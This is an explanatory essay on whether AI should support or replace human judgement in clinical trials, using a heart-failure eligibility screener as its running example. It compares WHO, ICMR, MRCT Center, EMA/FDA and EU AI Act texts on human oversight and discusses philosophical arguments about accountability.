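# Human judgement and AI in clinical research: what the principle of support, not substitution, requires

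## What does it mean for AI to support and not replace judgement in a trial?

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment, or a comparison such as a placebo, to learn whether the treatment works and what harm it does. Running a trial requires many judgements, such as whether a patient meets the entry conditions, whether she understands what she is agreeing to, whether the drug caused her new rash, and whether the results so far look bad enough to stop. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of the work behind each of these judgements. Research ethics guidance widely holds that AI may inform the decisions but should not replace the judgement of the people responsible for them.

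Support and substitution are easiest to tell apart in a single decision, such as whether one patient may enter a trial.

### One decision, made four ways

Suppose a hospital is recruiting for a trial of a heart-failure drug. The protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will run, lists the conditions for entry. The hospital can check some of these in a database, such as age or a recent potassium level. Symptoms of heart failure are harder to check because they are usually recorded in a doctor's free-text notes. The notes for one candidate, a woman of 71, mention breathlessness on the stairs. They also mention chronic lung disease, which could by itself explain the breathlessness.

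A person can decide alone. The investigator, who is responsible for the trial and its participants at that hospital, reads the patient's notes, examines her, looks at her heart scan, concludes that her heart is the cause and enrols her in the trial.

He can also decide with AI advice. A language model first processes the notes, marks her as meeting the symptom condition and displays the sentences behind that answer. The investigator reads them, notices that none deals with the lung disease, checks the heart scan and decides. He may well reach the same answer as the model. If an inspector later asks why this woman is in the trial, he can explain it from her record.

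With nominal sign-off, the same model gives the same answer, but he sees her name in a list of thirty, each with a green tick beside it, and signs the list at the end of a long clinic. He could tell the inspector only that the system had passed her.

AI can also decide alone. The model's answer goes straight into the enrolment software, which invites the candidate to a first visit. She still has to consent, but nobody on the staff has considered whether she belongs in the trial.

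AI supports judgement when a responsible person reaches the decision and can defend it, using the AI output as one input. AI substitutes for judgement when its output settles the matter, either because no person reviews it or because the review is only nominal. AI advice, as described above, is support. AI alone and nominal sign-off are both substitution, even though nominal sign-off can produce the same signed form as AI advice.

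*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes one such screening system, RECTIFIER, which uses a language model. Unlu and colleagues evaluated it on the clinical notes of candidates for a heart-failure trial. It found about 92 of every 100 eligible patients, while study staff found about 90. It wrongly passed about 6 of every 100 ineligible patients, while the staff wrongly passed about 16. It cost 11 cents a patient, against an estimated $34.75 for conventional screening in a late-stage trial. With results like these, a busy site might gradually start signing the list without checking it.

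The four versions don't show that a single AI system can support judgement about some patients in a trial and replace it for others. Suppose the site uses the system as a first filter, and the investigator carefully reviews everyone it passes. The system supports his judgement about those patients. But it replaces his judgement about the patients it rejects, because nobody reviews them, and they include about 8 in every 100 eligible patients.

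### Why a signature does not settle it

Trials rely on signatures, but a signed form does not prove that a person made the decision. The international standard for running drug trials is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical rules. It defines a signature as a mark that a person makes "to show expression of will" and to let others confirm who signed. The definition does not cover how the signer reached a view.

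The staff member who signs a consent form attests that the participant agreed freely and that someone explained the information accurately. When an investigator signs off trial data, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes the signature as confirmation that the data are, among other things, attributable, original and accurate, according to the trade report *EMA Clarifies Investigators Responsibilities Regarding the eCRF*. But an entry reading "eligible: yes" can meet those criteria even if the investigator signed without assessing the case, because the participant may really be eligible. The signature therefore doesn't show whether the investigator exercised judgement.

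A rougher test works better, which is to remove the AI's output from the investigator's explanation of a decision and see what remains. If the AI only advised, the notes, the examination and the heart scan remain, but if the investigator's sign-off was nominal, nothing does. It also helps to know whether the investigator had the time and information to disagree, and whether he ever has. The time stamps in trial software can help show this, since an investigator who enters thirty confirmations in two minutes has probably not considered each one.

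US device regulation contains a similar test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate decision-support software as a medical device if the software meets four criteria. These appear in the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics committees from a Harvard-affiliated centre for multi-regional trials and the review company WCG. One criterion requires the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them. This condition on the software's purpose makes support possible, but an investigator with thirty names to clear can still ignore the basis it shows him.

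Another of the four criteria excludes software that analyses medical images, and the crossing-out test is difficult to apply to images. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe TRANSFORM, a trial in which machine learning grades the plaque in participants' coronary arteries from CT scans. One group receives treatment whose intensity is based on the AI grading, and the other receives usual care based on standard risk factors. A cardiologist probably cannot redo such a grading by eye. But doctors cannot redo the chemistry of a blood test either, and nobody thinks that the laboratory has replaced them. They can defend their reliance on the measurement and what they then do about it, given everything else they know about the patient. On that view, an AI measurement can still be support if the treatment does not follow from it automatically, though the phrase "AI-guided treatment" does not specify whether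 it does.

Substituting AI for human judgement does not always lead to error. Aggarwal and Bhatt also report on software that Martí-Castellote and colleagues tried on 1,597 possible heart-failure events from the DELIVER trial. Normally a committee of doctors reads the records and decides whether each event counts. The software's classifications matched the committee's in 83% of cases. When human reviewers took over the 16% with the least certain classifications, agreement rose to 91%, and the estimated effect of the drug was almost the same as with the committee's rulings (hazard ratios of 0.76 and 0.77, where a figure below 1 means fewer events on the drug). The software still decided the other 84% of events, which is substitution by definition. Calling it substitution does not settle whether the principle should forbid it.

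### Automation bias and human oversight

AI can replace an investigator's judgement without anyone deciding that it should. Within months of a hospital introducing AI advice, the investigator's sign-off could become a formality without any change to the hospital's procedures. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook errors one would otherwise have noticed. The investigator may act on a wrong answer and enter the woman in the trial although her breathlessness comes from her lungs. He may also miss something the system failed to flag, such as a kidney result from last week that rules her out. Experiments with simulated prescribing have produced both kinds of mistake.

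Warning staff about automation bias may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, also attributes the bias to a system's design and the context of its use. Design includes choices such as showing a list of thirty green ticks or opening the screen on the lung disease.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what EU law requires for systems it classes as high-risk. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control.

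Oversight is easy to confuse with support, but only support requires a person to take part in each decision. Suppose enrolment software decides alone whom to invite, while a physician checks a sample of its decisions every Friday and can switch it off. This may be quite good human oversight, but it is still substitution, because nobody formed a judgement about any patient before the invitation was sent.

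### Who decides what in a trial

The investigator decides whether a patient can enter the trial, but other people have influenced that decision before he reads the patient's notes, and the patient makes the final decision about taking part.

A trial's sponsor is the company or institution that initiates it and takes responsibility for its management and financing. The sponsor usually writes the protocol, including the entry criteria. AI can be used even at this stage. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe models that search past trials and health records for the best entry criteria.

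The plan then goes to an independent ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB). The committee reviews the protocol, the consent materials and the way the trial will find its participants, and nobody may enrol until it approves. ICH recommends at least five members, including someone whose main interest lies outside medical science and someone independent of the institution. The committee can ask for changes, refuse approval, or later withdraw it. It judges whether the proposed way of deciding about the woman of 71 is acceptable, including any part AI plays, but it does not make the decision about her.

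The investigator decides patient by patient. ICH puts a qualified physician, or sometimes a dentist or another qualified professional, in charge of medical decisions in the trial. In the United Kingdom, other health professionals may now lead trials if medically trained colleagues support them, according to the government guidance *Clinical trials for medicines roles and responsibilities*. Investigators can delegate tasks such as screening to a nurse, but they keep the ultimate responsibility and must oversee the work. ICH refers to delegation to suitably qualified "persons or parties", an awkward description of software, and covers software separately as computerised systems that must be fit for their purpose. On a natural reading, then, the investigator is responsible in all four versions of the entry decision, including the two in which he did not make it.

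The participant decides whether to join, and may leave at any time. ICH defines informed consent as a process in which people confirm they are willing to take part after receiving information and having the chance to discuss whatever matters to their choice. A legally acceptable representative can consent for someone who is unable to, but the investigator cannot, even if sure that the trial would suit that person.

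The sponsor can set up an independent data monitoring committee to review safety and effectiveness at intervals while the trial is running. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the decision.

Deciding whether a patient may enter a trial involves several decisions that build on one another, with different people answerable for each. A trial can use AI to support judgement in one decision and replace it in the next, so asking whether the trial as a whole keeps humans in charge is too general to be very useful.

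### Kinds of AI use

Two classifications help describe AI's role in a study. *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) report on ethics review, divides the field into three types. The first is health-related research with data that uses AI, such as training a model on stored mammograms to recognise signs of breast cancer and comparing its accuracy with that of physicians. Patients need not interact with the model or the researchers. The second is research with AI tools, which uses AI to carry out a study that may be about something else. The eligibility screener belongs here. The third is research on AI tools, which studies the AI itself. WHO's example is a project that looked for signs of depression in the voices of 25 adolescents, all already in psychiatric treatment, as a step towards a tool for early detection.

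The MRCT Center uses a simpler division for studies that involve human participants. The AI either is the intervention, meaning that it acts on participants or directly influences what is done to them, or helps with the administration of research. TRANSFORM's plaque grading is an intervention, while software that transcribes interviews helps with administration. These categories roughly match WHO's distinction between research on AI tools and research with them. The mammogram study would often be excluded before this division applies, because it would not count as research involving human participants.

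How a system is classified affects how much review it gets. For AI as the intervention, the MRCT Center has a full set of questions on risk, safety and consent. Administrative AI gets a short checklist, and the MRCT Center accepts that it could fall outside an ethics committee's remit. The framework classes recruitment and eligibility evaluation as administrative, but it also lists the selection of participants among the uses of AI that call for heightened scrutiny in a trial. The screener could plausibly be classified either way, and the classification is not a very good guide to the danger. If the drug is unsafe for people with weak kidneys, a screening error can hurt the woman of 71 as badly as a wrong treatment recommendation could. The administrative checklist does at least cover whether people can review and override what the AI does.

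Neither classification says whether a use is support or substitution. A screener can advise or decide, and so can a system that selects treatment.

The last distinction is between locked AI systems, which stay fixed during a study, and adaptive ones, which change as they receive data or updates. A locked system's performance can still vary, because the patients can change, and a model trained on one hospital's notes may do worse on another's. But investigators can at least learn what errors it tends to make. If they find that the screener tends to overlook lung disease, they can check for it themselves. If the system adapts, that knowledge can go out of date without their noticing, and the version in use may no longer be the one the ethics committee approved.

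## Where is the principle written down, and how do the texts differ?

Doctors' associations, UN bodies, research councils and regulators have each written down a version of the principle that AI may inform decisions in a trial but not take them over. These versions are written for different readers and differ in legal force. The strongest wording is in guidance from WHO, which has no power to enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its duty of human oversight covers only the systems it classes as high-risk, and for most of those it requires only that people be able to monitor the AI and intervene.

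Some of these texts would rule out arrangements like the enrolment software that invites patients by itself while a physician checks a sample of its choices every Friday. Others would allow them if the risk were low or the software had performed well in tests.

### Who is responsible: Helsinki and CIOMS

The Declaration of Helsinki is the oldest of the texts. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted it in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* describes it as a "high-level ethical principles document intended to provide guidance". WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) covers medical research with human participants, including research on material or data that can identify them. Earlier versions addressed mainly physicians, but WMA now wants every person, team and organisation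 in medical research to uphold the principles.

The declaration never mentions AI. It places responsibility for protecting participants on physicians and other researchers, and never on the participants, even if they have consented. Researchers may not start a study unless they are confident that the risks have been adequately assessed and can be managed, so even if software estimates a risk, a researcher still has to be confident in the estimate. If the risks turn out to outweigh the potential benefits, researchers must assess whether to continue, change or stop the study.

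But making an investigator responsible for a decision doesn't quite require him to make it himself. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, an investigator who signs a software-generated list of thirty patients without reading their notes remains responsible for all thirty, and is answerable for letting the software decide. The Declaration doesn't clearly forbid him to do so.

The other long-standing text comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental association that WHO and UNESCO set up in 1949, according to Stratton's *The Revised International Guidelines for Ethical Health-Related Human Research*. CIOMS's 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* gives researchers, sponsors, ethics committees and health authorities a moral obligation to make sure that research respects and protects its participants.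 Before asking for consent, researchers must also satisfy themselves that the person has adequately understood the relevant facts, so CIOMS gives this judgement about an individual patient to the researcher. One guideline covers digital tools, but it deals mainly with privacy and consent to the use of data, not with software that makes decisions.

In its 2026 report on ethics review, WHO found that the Declaration of Helsinki, even after its 2024 revision, "does not yet fully consider" research through digital tools, and that the CIOMS guidelines "do not yet specifically address" the issues AI raises in health research. WHO still considers many of the CIOMS standards relevant, and it wants the World Medical Association and CIOMS to update their texts.

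Neither WMA nor CIOMS can make law, but WHO notes that most countries have adopted these ethical standards through laws or regulations. An investigator may therefore be legally bound by a duty that began as guidance. ICH's good clinical practice guideline, which puts a qualified professional in charge of medical decisions, often becomes binding in a similar way. As a result, much of the law that makes a person answerable for a trial participant contains little or nothing about AI.

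### Putting a person in control

WHO published six principles for AI in health in June 2021. The first, as UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reported, is to protect human autonomy. The full text, which the UN's telecommunications agency reissued as ITU (2022), opens with the concern that AI could transfer decisions to machines, or already has, and states that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Under this principle, developers should design AI to help clinicians and patients make informed decisions.

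Read alone, that sentence rules out the enrolment software, since whether a patient with heart failure should enter a drug trial is at least partly a medical decision. The sentences after it are less strict. WHO writes that human oversight may vary with the risk, although it should "always be meaningful". This could include choosing whether to use AI for a particular decision, varying how much discretion people keep, and building systems that rank several options instead of returning one. WHO says that such practices can ensure that a clinician can override decisions "made by AI systems", and can make machine autonomy "intrinsically reversible".

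A clinician can only override a decision that the machine has already made. So the passage first demands full human control, then describes arrangements in which AI decides and a person can reverse the decision. Someone defending the Friday check could cite the second half, but would then have to argue that reviewing a weekly sample is meaningful oversight. That would be hard to argue in the case of a patient whom the software wrongly rejected on Monday, if nobody reviews her case and she never learns that the trial existed.

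The same guidance also describes what WHO calls "human warranty". Patients and clinicians evaluate an AI system at agreed points during its development and after a hospital introduces it, so that it stays medically effective and open to questioning. France included a similar requirement in the revision of its bioethics law that its government endorsed in 2019. Human warranty requires people to supervise the algorithm but not to review individual cases, so a hospital could meet it in full and still let the software choose whom to invite.

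WHO wrote the 2021 principles for developers, clinicians, health administrators and governments, mostly with ordinary health care in mind. They are guidance, and the text contrasts ethical principles with human rights, which are legally binding.

WHO has since used wording even closer to "support, not substitution", but about AI in health policy-making. A central principle of its June 2026 discussion paper is that AI should augment human judgement and not automate it, according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*. People remain responsible for framing questions, judging the quality of the evidence and weighing ethical considerations. The paper concerns officials who draw on research, so an investigator can use the idea but can't cite it as a standard for trials.

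India's guidelines are written for research as well as care. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the country's main body for health research, produced the *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) because India had no regulatory framework for the field. They address almost everyone who might be involved, including developers, researchers, clinicians, ethics committees, sponsors and funders. Autonomy is one of their core principles. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *ICMR Releases Ethical Guidelines for AI in Healthcare and Biomedical research* (2023) summarises this as giving patients oversight and control over medical decisions that involve AI, and a consent process that lets them reject the technology.

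A patient's right to refuse AI gives the person who bears the risk a say in whether it is used at all, which the duties of professionals do not. The right does not guarantee her a careful investigator. The woman of 71 could accept the screener, and the investigator could then sign the list without looking at her notes. ICMR calls its guidelines a living document and plans to revise them as the ethics of AI develops. The guidelines include a review procedure and a checklist for ethics committees, which WHO considers useful because the committees would otherwise be unclear about their role.

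The most specific wording for trials is in the framework that the MRCT Center and WCG published in June 2025. Its section on human agency and oversight is meant to ensure that "human judgment remains central to decision-making processes", particularly when a decision affects diagnosis, treatment, disease prevention or well-being. Under the framework, researchers should keep control over how AI outputs influence the study and its participants. The safeguards are intended to prevent over-reliance on AI, deference to its recommendations and the loss of professional skill.

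"Central" is vague, since a person's judgement could be central to a process in which AI makes many of the decisions. The framework is more exact about timing. For AI that acts on participants or shapes their treatment, an ethics committee should make sure that investigators and health professionals review the outputs *before* these influence clinical or research decisions. Checking invitations after they have been sent, for example, would not meet this requirement.

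The framework has a weaker requirement for AI used in the administration of research. The protocol should describe how people can review the AI's decisions or override them if necessary, and a check each Friday might satisfy that. Since an eligibility screener could plausibly fall into either class, its classification can determine whether a person must look at each case or only needs to be able to intervene.

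The framework has no legal force of its own. It is written for American ethics committees, covers only US regulations, and complements existing regulatory tools. A committee can still give the framework practical effect by refusing to approve a trial until the sponsor changes the plan.

### "Human-centric" principles for drug development

In January 2026, EMA and FDA, the EU and US drug regulators, issued ten joint principles on AI. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a medicine's life, including laboratory work, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval.

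None of the ten principles requires a person to make a decision. The first is the closest in tone, stating that the development and use of AI should "align with ethical and human-centric values". The text does not define these values or specify who must make which decisions. A sponsor that expected patients to benefit could call almost any system human-centric, even one that enrols them without human review.

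The second principle has more content. It states that validation, risk mitigation and oversight should be proportionate to the context of use (the AI's role and scope) and to the model's risk. In the FDA's separate draft framework for judging whether a model is credible, that risk depends on how much the output influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If regulators apply the principle in the same way, a system that decides alone will need more testing and oversight than one that advises. That would give sponsors a reason to keep a person involved, but would not oblige them to. The principle also calls for "oversight", not "human oversight", so scheduled performance checks might count.

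The wide scope probably explains some of this restraint. If a company uses AI to predict which of several thousand compounds are toxic, requiring a scientist to judge each one would defeat the purpose. That requirement is much more reasonable when deciding whether to give a patient an experimental drug. A text that covers both uses can hardly apply it to every use.

The eighth principle may do more to protect judgement than the first. Under it, developers should assess the performance of "the complete system including human-AI interactions". For the heart-failure screener, this means measuring how often the investigator and the software together admit the wrong patient, as well as how accurate the software is by itself. Such a test could expose nominal sign-off, which a rule requiring only a human signature would miss. If investigators confirm nearly every suggestion, including wrong ones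 that the testers have planted, their signatures add very little.

But an assessment of this kind could also count against human review. If the screener did better alone than with the investigator, the ten principles would not oblige the sponsor to keep the investigator. AI systems should still comply with existing legal and ethical standards under the principles, including good-practice rules such as good clinical practice. A sponsor therefore still needs a responsible investigator, even though the principles contain no rule about human decisions. That obligation comes from the older rules, which the EMA and FDA text leaves in place.

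The principles are not binding. The two agencies intend them as a foundation for good practice and suggest that follow-up work may inform regulation in different jurisdictions. The principles address regulators and standards organisations as much as the companies that develop medicines.

### WHO's considerations for AI research

WHO's report on AI-related health research, published on 21 July 2026, deals more directly with research ethics than the other texts do. WHO chose to offer "considerations" rather than rules, so the report does not turn "full control" into a rule for trials. It describes the considerations as "merely a starting point" and hopes they will help others develop standards. The report is mainly for ethics committees and researchers, but it also addresses funders, journals, regulators and governments.

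WHO does defend human judgement in the report's discussion of automation bias. It writes that physicians have to be able to trust an algorithm but should not "simply rubber-stamp the recommendation of a machine". It also warns that language models are likely to encourage this bias, even in experts. As a remedy, it suggests only that research projects may need to examine how best to introduce a tool so that people do not misuse it.

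The warning does not reappear in the list of considerations at the end. According to the list, researchers should get training, test for errors before they involve participants, disclose which AI tools they use and how well these perform, and share the results of internal evaluations, including negative ones. Ethics committees could ask for assessments of the risks, the impact and the data behind the AI. The list does not include having a person make, or even review, each decision about a participant. This omission is surprising because the same organisation wrote the 2021 principle, although a committee could still raise the matter when it discusses a risk assessment.

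WHO notes that reviewers do not yet apply its 2021 principles to AI research. Only some ethics committees have added AI ethics to their procedures, and they may be doing so piecemeal. A trial with sites in several countries may therefore have to meet a different standard at each site. The sponsor of the heart-failure trial could face a committee in Delhi that expects patients to be able to refuse the screener, and another in Boston that classes the screener as administrative and asks very little about it.

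The report also describes a firmer version of the principle in scientific publishing. The World Association of Medical Editors restricts authorship to humans because an AI tool cannot be accountable for a paper. One leading journal lets authors use language models if they take complete responsibility for the content and acknowledge the use. Editors can enforce these rules by rejecting manuscripts. The rules protect the integrity of published work, but they apply too late to protect a patient whom AI wrongly admitted to the trial.

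### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is the only text discussed here that creates binding duties specifically about human oversight of AI. It applies across the member states. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them professionally, as a hospital does when it runs an eligibility screener.

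Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures that let people understand, override and stop the AI must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

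In general, Article 14 requires that a person *can* intervene. It goes further only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators could have required human confirmation in medicine too, but they did not. Under Article 14 a hospital could therefore let a high-risk system act on its decisions before a person reviews them, provided that the oversight was effective for the risk involved. It is doubtful that reviewing a weekly sample would be enough if a wrong decision could harm someone within days.

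Many AI systems in trials fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears on a list in the Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients but not the selection of trial participants. It can also be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs independent assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Software that grades arterial plaque to guide treatment would probably qualify as a high-risk device once it was on the European market. The heart-failure screener probably would not be high-risk unless it counted as a medical device.

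The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A hospital that built a screener only for its own trials would have a good claim to this exemption, but would lose it for any later use in routine care. The claim is weaker for a commercial language model, because its maker built it for general use.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development of AI before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A team can rely on it when training a model on stored mammograms, but not when trying the model on patients in a clinic. Where the Act's rules on real-world testing apply, testers must get informed consent from participants and make sure that people can effectively reverse or disregard the AI's output. Any requirement for ethics review still applies.

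WHO observes that the Act does not specifically address AI-related health research, but suggests that ethics committees could borrow its method of sorting systems by risk. They would scrutinise high-risk projects and might give the others a faster review. WHO does not prescribe this, and it warns that even low-risk research can mislead a whole field if the methods are poor.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for the uses on the Act's list, and the later one for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Duties under Article 14 could therefore begin to apply partway through a four-year trial that starts now, although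 systems already in service by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

### The texts compared

The demand that a person decide is strongest in guidance and weakest in law. Once Article 14 applies, a sponsor could comply by letting high-risk AI decide first and giving a competent person the power to reverse its decisions. The MRCT Center advises that when AI affects treatment, someone should review its output before anyone acts on it. In both cases, older rules still make an investigator responsible for the participants, whether a person or AI made the decision.

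| Text | Main addressees | Legal force | What it asks about human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 (WMA) | Physicians and everyone else in medical research | Guidance; many countries adopt its standards in law | Researchers are responsible for participants; no mention of AI |
| International guidelines, 2016 (CIOMS) | Researchers, sponsors, ethics committees, health authorities | Guidance; many countries adopt its standards in law | Researchers judge whether people understand before they consent; nothing specific on AI |
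| WHO guidance, 2021 (reissued by ITU) | Developers, clinicians, administrators, governments | Guidance | People keep full control of medical decisions; oversight varies with risk but is always meaningful |
| Indian guidelines, 2023 (ICMR) | Developers, researchers, clinicians, ethics committees, sponsors, funders | National ethics guidance | Patients have control over decisions involving AI and may refuse it |
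| Review framework, 2025 (MRCT Center and WCG) | US ethics committees | Voluntary | Judgement stays "central"; people review outputs that affect care before anyone acts on them |
| Joint principles, January 2026 (EMA and FDA) | Regulators, standards bodies, medicine developers | Non-binding | "Human-centric" values, oversight in proportion to risk, and tests of people and AI together; no rule that a person must decide |
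| Report on ethics review, July 2026 (WHO) | Ethics committees and researchers | Considerations, not rules | Physicians should not rubber-stamp AI; no consideration requires a human decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI, with related duties for deployers | Binding law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system |

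## Why should a person decide if AI may decide better?

The guidance is clearer about who should stay in charge of a trial than about why. Both AI and people make mistakes, and on some tasks people make more. The heart-failure screener, for instance, wrongly passed fewer ineligible patients than study staff did. If the case for human judgement depended on people being more accurate, it would already be hard to defend for that task.

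A better argument separates decisions about facts from decisions about values. A decision about facts, such as whether a tumour has grown since the last scan, has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and researchers can measure whether people or AI find it more often. A decision about values might be whether a one-in-fifty chance of serious bleeding is acceptable for this person in return for a drug that may not work. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about that. Most decisions in a trial involve both facts and values.

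| Decision | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| May she enter the trial? | Does her breathlessness come from her heart? | Is the risk acceptable for her, given what she might gain? |
| Should she stay on the drug after a scan? | Has the tumour grown? | Is the chance of more time worth the sickness the drug causes? |
| What should happen about her new rash? | Did the drug cause it? | How bad must a side effect be before she stops? |
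| Should the trial end early? | How likely is it that the drug does harm? | How much evidence of harm is enough, if stopping could cost future patients a good treatment? |

### Someone has to answer for the decision

The most common argument for human judgement is about accountability. When a decision in a trial harms a participant, someone must answer for it, and software can't. Since nobody can fairly answer for a decision they did not control, a person has to make the decision.

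*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool that has no capacity for moral choice. Few people dispute that software lacks this capacity, and a hospital has no way to discipline a screening tool, although it can switch it off.

The premise about control is less secure. Its best-known defence is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so takes on responsibility for using it, while the manufacturer answers for defects. But a machine that learns while it operates can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. If it then causes harm, Matthias argues, it would be unjust to blame either, and he calls the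 result a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A false alarm can cause a patient great expense and distress, yet Matthias thinks the programmer did the best anyone could. He considers having an expert verify each diagnosis, but rejects the idea because the system was meant for places without an expert. He writes that nobody would need such machines if every one came with an expert.

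A hospital running a trial could close the responsibility gap by having its expert, the investigator, check every case, but it would then lose some of the savings that made the software attractive. Matthias himself thought that society could not do without learning machines and that morality and law would have to adapt. He did not conclude that people should keep these decisions. His argument also fits adaptive AI better than a locked screener whose error rate the site has measured. He replies, correctly, that a measured error rate cannot rule out an error in a particular case, but investigators already answer for their use of blood tests, which have the same limitation.

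Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on what responsibility means. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, separates blame from answerability, the duty to explain oneself to those affected. He draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes no explanation, because people have no general obligation to guard against breaking vases.

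Doctors have an obligation to prevent harm to their patients, so a doctor who relies on an AI's wrong diagnosis is answerable for it. She may have a good justification, which is that the AI was better at diagnosis than she was. Giubilini also reports an objection from Lang and colleagues, who think this justification assumes, without showing, that an AI better than the doctor is good enough. Patients might be owed a minimum level of accuracy that neither reaches.

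That objection raises the standard the doctor must meet, but it does not restore the premise about control. People can answer for a decision they chose to hand over if they had a duty to the person harmed. So the argument from accountability shows that a named person must answer for the use of the screener and be able to defend its quality, but not that this person must decide about each patient.

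### Control without deciding every case

Even if the investigator can answer for decisions he did not make, he still needs some real control over how the software makes them. The most developed account of such control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but not on what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, intended for civilian systems as well.

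They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those facts or reasons changed. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A trial screener could fail in the same way. Suppose the protocol excludes people with weak kidneys because the drug could harm them. A screener that excludes them because of their kidney results is tracking the reason for the rule. If it excludes them because the kidney clinic lays out its notes differently, it will look just as accurate until it screens a patient whose notes come from another clinic.

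The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider commanders responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a trial if the software company knows where its screener fails and the investigator signs without knowing.

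Nominal sign-off therefore does not count as meaningful control, even though a person is "in the loop". But the two philosophers also reject the view that a person must make a new decision each time the system acts. If a sponsor had tested what the enrolment software responds to, limited it to records it handles well, and put a trained physician in charge who accepted responsibility for it, the software might satisfy both conditions while inviting patients by itself, which would still be substitution. Requiring a person to decide every case therefore needs a further argument beyond meaningful human control. Such control also does not make a use acceptable, since people can fully control a system that serves a bad purpose.

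### What the record leaves out

Another argument for human judgement is that AI works from data, which leaves out some of what matters about a patient. A person who meets the patient can find out what is missing, so a person should decide. The woman of 71 might mention that she now sleeps sitting up, which suggests a heart problem. She might also mention that the daughter who drives her to hospital is about to move abroad, which could make a trial with weekly visits miserable.

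Once the investigator types the first detail into the notes, the AI can use it too. The argument shows that somebody should talk to the participant before the decision, and perhaps that the decision should wait until then, but not that the investigator will weigh the detail better than the AI.

Drawing out such details may not even require a person. Lantos, a physician and bioethicist, writes that when he was seriously ill, chatbots were better than his doctors at understanding what was going on. If his experience is typical, he expects AI to counsel patients while doctors perform procedures such as inserting stents. One patient's experience proves little, but it is a reason not to defend human judgement by claiming that machines will never be good with people.

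A related claim is that doctors treat individuals, not populations. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (2026) points out that a system with 90% accuracy still harms many individuals, and argues that accuracy cannot replace clinical responsibility. This is a good reason to have someone who will answer to the patients harmed by the system's errors. It is not a reason to prefer a human reader, because a doctor who is right 85% of the time harms more patients.

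The daughter's move is a different sort of detail because its importance depends on what the woman is willing to put up with, which no reader, however skilled, can determine from the notes.

### Errors nobody has foreseen

Human review can also guard against errors that developers did not think to test for, because a person with a different background might notice them. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, some of these patients could have died. Such errors also spread further than one doctor's bad habits, since every site that uses the software repeats them.

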